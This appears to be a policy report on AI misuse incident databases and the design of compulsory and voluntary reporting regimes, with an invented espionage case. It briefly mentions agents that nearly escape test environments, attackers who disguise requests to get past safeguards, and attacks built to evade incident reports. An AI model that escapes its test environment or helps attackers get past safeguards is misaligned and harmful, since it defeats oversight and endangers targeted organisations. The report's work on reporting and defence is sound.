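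The texts of the AIID's reports proved more useful than the counts. The researchers combined these texts with their knowledge of the industry to identify the phases of Waymo's early tests, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. They conclude that expert panels should declare the phases, with help from models. However, they had already analysed the state's data, so this was not a blind test of expert judgement.

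Their other case, deepfakes, is closer to misuse. In the raw data, which cover 296 incidents, the count surged in 2023, but after the researchers corrected for press interest and the availability of tools, the estimated turning point was March 2022. They measured availability by the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Stars reflect programmers' interest, not how many fakes people make. They also link the turning point to the programs Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, which fits the raw count better than the corrected one.

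The six-phase rules classified deepfakes since March 2022 as endemic with effective countermeasures. The researchers also used their judgement here, changing the label to endemic without effective countermeasures because they saw no evidence that any measure had reduced the risk overall. They may be right, but a government that relied on the model alone would have concluded that its policies were working.

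News outlets can quickly pick up such labels and present them as research findings. Abraham and colleagues recount that an AIID blog post described fraud with deepfakes as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. The claim may be true, but it was based on an editor's reading of news articles.

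### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

The overlap between two incident databases could give a rough estimate of how many misuse cases are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. Epidemiologists apply it to overlapping lists of patients.

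All the numbers in this example are illustrative. One source lists 40 cases, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both. The second source therefore found 12 of the first source's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all cases, its 30 cases are 30% of the total:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two sources together list 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 appear in neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance affects the overlap, and a standard formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 65 to 130 for the total number of cases.

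The main assumption is that a case in one source is as likely as any other case to appear in the other source. The table shows what happens when this or another assumption fails. The true total is 100 in every row except the one on unpublished cases.

| Problem | Change in the example | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources read the same newspapers | 20 shared cases instead of 12 | 60 | Too low |
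| Each source specialises in cases the other ignores | 6 shared cases | 200 | Too high |
| Neither source would ever publish certain cases | 50 additional hidden cases, so the true total is 150 | 100 | Too low |
| The analyst misses matches because the names differ | 8 matches found | 150 | Too high |
| The analyst matches cases that are different | 16 matches found | 75 | Too low |
| One source lists ten of its cases twice | 50 entries instead of 40 | 125 | Too high |

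The MIT tracker is an extreme example of dependence. Comparing its 1,600 incidents with the same 1,600 in the AIID would give an estimated total of 1,600, as if no case were missing. The AIID and AIM are less dependent, but they probably share many news sources, which lowers the estimate. AIM's split entries raise it, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Sources that learn of cases in different ways would be a better pair, such as fraud complaints to the police and an AI company's list of banned accounts. But matching cases would be difficult because the complaints identify victims and the list identifies accounts. An analyst could at least show how much the estimate depends on matching by calculating it with only the certain matches, then adding the probable ones. If eight of the 12 matches were certain and four probable, the estimate would be 150 using only the certain matches and 100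 using all 12.

### Independence from the companies

The databases' best defence is that their editors do not work for the AI companies and that anyone can use the results. A victim or journalist can submit an embarrassing case to the AI Incident Database (AIID) even if the AI company left it out of its own threat report. Users can download the whole database, and the AIID publishes charts of its growth, reporting delays and the outlets it relies on. Critics can therefore measure many of its biases themselves, which they cannot do with the confidential reports that companies send to American state offices.

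Independent collections can also cover misuse that no AI company sees, such as crimes committed with open-weight models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues for gathering reports from everyone involved in supplying and using an AI system.

For hacking and espionage, however, the databases are less independent than they look. Anthropic supplied the evidence for two of the three cases in the table above, and CERT-UA supplied it for the third. If they had not disclosed it, the AIID's editors would probably have had nothing to record. The editors can add criticism from outside researchers and correct a company's framing, but they cannot inspect its users' accounts.

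Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present the AIID's counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible denominator and explain how coverage is biased. They also warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents.

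## Designing a reporting regime for AI misuse

Incident databases depend on what others choose to disclose. A reporting regime would settle in advance who must disclose misuse, to whom and how quickly. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven design choices in every system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

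The purpose of a reporting regime affects all the other design choices. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from past events and holding someone responsible for them. They found that few systems do both well, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. Their framework is mainly about safety and rights, so it gives less attention to a third purpose, warning people, which matters a great deal in misuse cases. A criminal may be robbing the next victim while the company writes its report, so the regime has to issue warnings before it does anything else.

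### The main proposals

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the strictest rules. A provider would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The provider would then have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakens a claim in the case. The agency could coordinate the emergency response, demand access to the model and the attacker's prompts, and order all relevant providers to improve their safeguards.

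GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, also relies on compulsory reporting, but it responds mainly to control incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. It proposes extending the existing laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specifying which data developers must preserve.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, favors a national hub for voluntary reporting, probably at NIST. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. A central authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies could adapt to their sectors.

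Matias and Zhang wrote their October 2026 memo in response to New York's law. They object to the law's computing-power threshold because a smaller model can also do damage if it has tools and runs without supervision.

| Proposal | Who reports | Trigger | Compulsory | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Providers of frontier models | An event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Yes, within 24 hours | The agency investigates and can order changes |
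| GovAI | Frontier developers | Incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Yes, with trial safe harbours | Independent investigation of serious cases |
| Dixon and Frase | Companies, professionals and the public | Set by a common framework | Partly | An independent investigation agency |
| Croxton and colleagues | Anyone | Actual or plausible harm, as the OECD defines it | No | Hub staff follow up credible reports |
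| Matias and Zhang | Everyone in the supply chain | Risk judged by autonomy, setting and tools | Builds on New York's law | Common standards for analysing incidents |

### Who reports, and whether they must

A company that reports misuse of its model risks bad publicity and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to victims and competitors. This is the main argument for making reporting mandatory, and experience in other industries supports it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, supply 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Dixon and Frase write that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

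There is also some evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of American states that made firms report data breaches to the state's Attorney General. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. But the study supports compulsory reporting of AI misuse only indirectly, because it concerns firms' own security, whereas an AI company would be reporting its customers' crimes.

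Mandatory reporting gives a company a reason to look less hard for misuse, and gives its lawyers a reason to read every definition narrowly. Both problems get worse as the duty gets broader. The best compromise is probably to require reports only when a company already has good reason to believe that a user is attacking someone, and to keep all other reporting voluntary. Regulators could then check for under-reporting by auditing a random sample of banned accounts.

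Money could also encourage participation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A company that kept quiet could then lose its deposit, but only if someone found out.

A reporting duty on frontier developers alone would miss companies that build services on other companies' models. Customers tend to complain to the business they deal with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The operator of a dating app may therefore hear about a fraud long before the developer of the underlying model does, and needs a way to report it.

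### What triggers a report

Ortega's trigger can require a report before an attack does any damage. In one of the paper's examples, a provider has claimed that its model cannot help someone without hacking expertise intercept communications at critical infrastructure. It then discovers that the model is helping an attacker do so at an electricity substation. The provider has to report this even if the attack does not interrupt the power supply, whereas the American state laws would not require a report until the attack had caused harm.

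Because the provider writes the claims, it has an incentive to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this weakness and suggests that the agency review each document before the model's release. The trigger also depends on what an event reveals about the model. Once an attack has disproved a claim, a second attack by the same method may not weaken the claim further, and so may not trigger a report, even though the second victim needs a warning just as much.

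A simpler rule for misuse would require a company to report when it reasonably believes that a user is attacking an identifiable organisation or group of people, whether or not the attack has succeeded. This would cover spying, extortion and large frauds without companies having to work out whether the losses have reached a threshold. It would not cover a user who asks for help with a dangerous virus but has no particular target, so biological and similar weapons need a separate trigger, such as a determined attempt by someone with access to a laboratory.

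Exceptions to the trigger need careful drafting, because companies will use them. Some states in Kesari's study exempted breaches of encrypted data, and firms there did not report thefts even when the thief also took the decryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints. The condition on human oversight in the American state laws leaves a similar gap.

GovAI wants to make reporting near misses compulsory, but the AI companies disagree. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that broad duties would make serious cases harder to spot and that voluntary channels suit early warnings better. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to do the reporting, but a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite partly supports their argument. In that study, 82% of reported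 incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

How a near miss should be reported depends on its kind. It is fairly unusual for an agent to almost escape from its test environment, and engineers can learn from it when it happens. Refused requests are far more common, and most are of little use to an investigator. A company could report refusals as yearly totals and send individual reports only when a user names a target or reveals a serious plan.

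### How soon

Ortega defends the 24-hour limit by comparing it with deadlines in other dangerous industries. American laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on the severity of the incident. Abraham and colleagues would also vary the deadline, from 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

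The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause already. This is a good reason not to ask for the cause on the first day, but companies could still be asked for a warning. Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe incidents soon after discovery and add details later. Ortega's first notice is also a brief account of the events, their effects and what the provider has done.

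International companies would face several deadlines at once. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and found their time limits impossible to compare. Some provisions use the deadline from an older law for a particular sector. If governments accepted the same first notice, a company could file it once, by the shortest deadline, and use the time saved to investigate.

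### Which body: lessons from aviation

In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots about the incident. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood the same instruction and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this accident.

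The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, says the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from using the system. Since 1976, NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight.

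According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each aviation safety report within five working days and combine reports of the same event into one record. They remove everything that could identify the reporter, and they destroy the original report. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days avoids a fine or a suspended licence if the violation involved no crime or accident and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

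A neutral host is not enough on its own. NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to immunity and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early. They doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information, would be as willing to take part.

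Aviation also differs from AI misuse in ways that affect the design:

- The immunity is for honest mistakes, and misuse is deliberate. An AI company could receive protection for having failed to stop a criminal, but the criminal could not.
- NASA deletes names and destroys originals. In a misuse case, the account, the server and the victim's name are often the most useful parts of the report, and the police may need the originals as evidence.
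- Five working days is acceptable for a badly painted taxiway but too slow for a break-in.
- A mountain does not change its position after NASA publishes a warning about it, whereas attackers read reports and change their methods.

The idea of separating reporting from punishment still applies. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST partly because it does not enforce rules, and they doubted that CISA had the expertise for dangers such as biological weapons. Ortega's agency would both receive reports and give orders, which would give it more power but could make companies more guarded. Shaffer Shane proposed a team within the British government's technology department to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents.

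Whoever receives misuse reports needs staff on duty around the clock and a current list of people to call, which many national CERTs already have. It doesn't need expertise in every subject. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious ships, and forwards each to the right agency. A national desk for AI misuse could do the same and tell the regulator only that a company had reported and when. A single desk would also avoid the confusion in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements.

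### Case numbers and overload: lessons from CVE

Two companies can discuss the same case of AI misuse without realising it. Security companies had this problem with software flaws until the CVE system gave flaws common numbers. According to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year*, the program published more than 250,000 entries between 1999 and the end of 2024. MITRE runs the program but does not have to number every flaw itself. CISA, the program's sponsor, counted 453 organisations with the authority to assign numbers, and many reserve blocks of them in advance.

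A system of shared case numbers that many people can assign would suit AI misuse. An AI company could assign a number at any hour without waiting for an official, and others could add later reports to the same case. But a software flaw stays in a particular product until someone fixes it, while a criminal operation can split, move to another model or turn out to be part of a larger operation. The system would therefore need a way to merge and divide cases, with old numbers pointing to the new ones. AI misuse also has no equivalent of the software update that makes it safe to publish the details of a flaw.

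CVE's recent history shows that a reporting system can fail for lack of money. In April 2025, the program's government contract was about to expire, and The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that no new entries would have been added after a lapse. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated it, and the program now appears to have a protected place in CISA's budget, according to sources cited in Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*.

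A reporting system can also be overloaded. NIST runs a separate database that adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, Cyber Security News reports, and although NIST's staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than before, they could not keep up. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It moved most unprocessed entries from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled" and usually no longer calculates a severity score if the submitter has supplied one, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Just Security, a law and policy website, cites forecasts of 50,000 new entries in 2026, before accounting for AI models that find flaws by themselves.

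A desk for AI misuse could run into the same trouble, particularly if companies used AI to write their reports. A narrow duty to report and a form that lets software sort reports by urgency would help. Croxton and colleagues want a form that accepts a lot of information but requires very little, which makes reporting easy but moves some of the work to the recipient. Their estimate of $10–25 million a year for the hub may be too low for a compulsory regime with staff on duty at night. Funding for CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyberattacks, was $73.9 million in 2024, before its duties had taken effect.

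### Liability, competition and trade secrets

Fear of lawsuits is a common reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. GovAI wants to try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly. India's national guidelines go further by separating reports to its AI incident database from penalties.

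A safe harbour can also protect too much. If everything in a report became unusable in court, a company could keep embarrassing documents from victims who sue it by including them in the report. The protection should therefore cover the act of reporting and the text of the report, while the underlying logs and emails remain available to a court. Companies that report late or mislead the desk should lose this protection. EU aviation law suggests that such a balance is possible. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, it combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of reporters and the removal of identifying details.

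Companies may respond to legal risk by keeping fewer records. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which would limit this, but how long they must keep the data also matters. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who works slowly may go unnoticed for longer than that.

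Competition law is another obstacle, because the AI companies that would exchange information about customers are rivals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists it with liability and restrictive contracts, and proposes a dedicated organisation for sharing AI security information. The Frontier Model Forum says its information-sharing agreement was designed to comply with competition law and lets members use shared information only for safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details about how the agreement worked in practice. The Forum has since called the first year's results "promising" but gave no figures that outsiders could check.

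A shared blacklist could let one company's suspicion shut a customer out of every major AI service. To prevent this, the desk could send companies the attacker's methods and technical traces without the customer's name, and each company would have to find its own evidence before banning anyone. Reports should also leave out prices, product plans and customer lists.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a warning rarely has to include them. A victim needs to know which server received its files, but not how the AI company's classifier works. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses. They also describe an attacker who breaks into a system to force its owner to reveal secrets in the report. Investigators could inspect the most sensitive records on the company's premises, so that the desk holds less for someone to steal.

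### Who investigates, and what others learn

A misuse case can require two investigations. The police or an intelligence agency looks for the culprit, while someone else works out why the AI company's safeguards failed. Ortega would give the second task to the agency that receives the reports. Dixon and Frase prefer an independent board like those that investigate transport accidents. The American transport board has no power to make rules, which Wei and Heim say makes companies more cooperative. After the board investigates, the FAA decides whether to change the rules. A similar board for AI would need staff with considerable technical skill. Many people with that skill work for the AI companies, so Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

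The results have to reach the people who can use them without also teaching criminals. This is hard because attackers who know what a report contains can adapt to it. Pustozerova and colleagues describe attacks designed not to show up in incident reports. Even statistics can reveal something useful to attackers. Suppose the desk publishes figures for a type of attack only once it has ten cases. Someone who files nine false reports and then sees the figure appear knows that there was at least one real case. The desk can prevent this by verifying reporters before it counts their reports.

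Readers also need different details at different times. The victim should get the relevant server addresses and times immediately. Other defenders can have them once publication no longer helps the attacker, often when the AI company bans the accounts. A method of getting past safeguards should go only to other AI companies until they have tested their own models. The public can wait for a summary, which should include the mistakes the company and the desk made.

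Croxton and colleagues would reward contributors with earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. Others could refuse to share their own reports, but they would not get that access. This is safe only if the hub checks who its contributors are. Otherwise a criminal could file a plausible report and receive warnings about the investigation.

### A two-stage design in an espionage case

A minimal regime could have five rules:

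1. The deadline starts when a company reasonably believes that a user is attacking an identifiable organisation or group of people.
2. Within 24 hours, the company sends a short notice to a national desk that is open around the clock.
3. The desk's system issues a case number immediately, and all later reports of the operation use it.
4. The company sends a full report within 30 days, and updates in between if victims need them.
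5. The company remains free to warn victims directly.

In this invented case, state-backed spies use a key stolen from a furniture maker to run an AI agent. They target a port authority, two engineering firms and a foreign ministry.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 hours before the deadline starts | A classifier flags the furniture maker's account. |
| Hour 0 | An investigator at the AI company sees the agent running commands inside the port authority's network. The deadline starts, and the company saves its records. |
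| Hour 3 | The company sends the early notice and receives case number M-0417. |
| Hour 4 | The desk's duty officer checks the details by phone and calls the port authority's security team. |
| Hour 5 | The port authority disconnects a server. The AI company cancels the key and warns the furniture maker. |
| Hour 9 | The desk reaches both engineering firms, and the ministry through its country's CERT. |
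| Hour 22 | A security company working for one engineering firm reports an attack under its own name for the spies. The desk finds the same server address in both reports and adds the second to M-0417. |
| Hour 30 | The AI company confirms that the spies copied passwords from the port authority. The desk sends the server addresses to other CERTs and a description of the agent's behaviour to other AI companies. |
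| Day 3 | Another AI company recognises the behaviour, bans an account and reports it under M-0417. |
| Day 30 | The first AI company sends its full report. |
| Day 90 | The desk publishes a summary. |

The early notice contains only what helps the desk to warn people:

| Field | Early notice, hour 3 | Full report, day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The investigator on duty, with a phone number | The team responsible for the case |
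| Start of the misuse | Unknown | 11 days before hour 0 |
| Discovery | Hour 0 | First alert 14 hours earlier, confirmed at hour 0 |
| Status | Attack under way | Key cancelled at hour 5 |
| Targets and harm | Four names, one apparent break-in | Two break-ins, two failed attempts, stolen passwords |
| Technical traces | Two server addresses, with times | Also three file fingerprints and ATT&CK codes |
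| Account holder | Furniture maker, possibly a victim | Confirmed victim of a stolen key |
| Model and safeguards | Blank | Model version, and how the spies disguised their requests |
| Role of the AI | Blank | The agent chose most steps, and people chose the targets |
| Attribution | Blank | State-backed group, moderate confidence |
| Who may see it | Victims and CERTs | Traces for all defenders, safeguards for investigators only |

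The port authority hears about the attack four hours after the deadline starts, but 18 hours after the classifier's alert and more than 11 days after the misuse began. Faster reporting cannot recover those 11 days. Even the four-hour time depends on the duty officer having a phone number for the port authority. If the officer had only a general email address, the port authority might not read the warning until the next working day, as happened with OpenAI's message to Services Australia.

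The early notice could also be wrong. The "spies" might be professional testers the port authority had hired, which a phone call would quickly reveal. The notice should therefore not lead automatically to a ban or a police raid. For the same reason, the account-holder field allows for a victim. Otherwise, the desk might treat the furniture maker as a suspect.

The problem is harder if the desk's own government would rather keep quiet. It might want to watch the spies, or the spies might work for an ally or even for the government itself. The fifth rule exists for this situation. The AI company can still call the ministry, although a government could pressure it not to, and no reporting form can prevent that.

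### The same attack with an open-weight model

Now suppose the spies download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server. No AI company sees the prompts, so nobody has an account to flag or an API key to cancel. Five weeks after the break-in, a security company finds a strange program on the port authority's network. The program contains instructions to a language model.

The regime still works as a warning system if it accepts this report. The security company sends the early notice with two server addresses and marks the AI's role as "suspected", and the desk warns other organisations as before. But if the desk requires proof that the attacker used AI, the warning has to wait for an analysis that may take days. The same numbering system should therefore accept reports of ordinary cyberattacks, and reporters can add the evidence of AI later.

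The full report will have more gaps. The program may reveal which model the spies used, but without their server nobody can establish how they used the model or whether people chose each step. The model's developer could use the prompts to improve the next version's safeguards, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Ortega leaves open-weight models outside the proposal but suggests in a footnote that the host could be responsible for reporting. How much this would help depends on the host. A service that runs the model for its customers, as Hugging Face did in the LAMEHUG case, may have records of the requests. A company that only rents out servers usually knows the customer's payment details and network address, and would have to search the rented servers to learn more. Such a company could reasonably be required to preserve its records when the desk sends it a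 case number, but not to monitor everything its customers do.

Sometimes no company hosts the model being misused. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device. Only victims and the people who defend them could report such an attack, so a regime built around AI companies would miss it. Matias and Zhang's proposal to gather reports from the whole supply chain would close some of this gap.

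### How to judge the regime

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have published official records since 2024 of how they received or handled specific AI incidents. This is a useful minimum, because a law and an email address do not show that anyone reads the reports. A desk could publish more detailed measures every year:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
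|---|---|---|
| Median delay | Time from the company's reasonable belief to the victim's receipt of a warning | Hides the slowest cases and the time before detection |
| Share acted on | Notices after which someone blocked a server, changed passwords or opened an investigation, divided by all notices | Rises if companies report only the most obvious cases |
| Duplicates resolved | Duplicate reports linked to the right case within a week, divided by all duplicates that a later audit finds | Depends on how thorough the audit is |
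| False notices | Notices that the desk withdraws after checking, divided by all notices | A very low share may mean that companies wait too long |
| Coverage | Cases from a survey of victims that the desk already had, divided by all suitable cases in the survey | Victims may not know about the attack, or about the AI |

The median can be short even when some victims wait a long time. If five victims wait 4, 6, 9, 30 and 400 hours, the median is nine hours, although one of them waits almost 17 days. The desk should therefore also publish the longest delays and the time between the start of the misuse and its detection.

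None of these figures measures how many crimes the regime prevented. After 50 years, NASA calls the number of aviation accidents its system has prevented "unknowable". If countries or states adopt similar rules at different times, researchers could compare losses before and after, as Kesari did with identity theft. They would need to survey victims before the rules take effect and ask the same questions afterwards.
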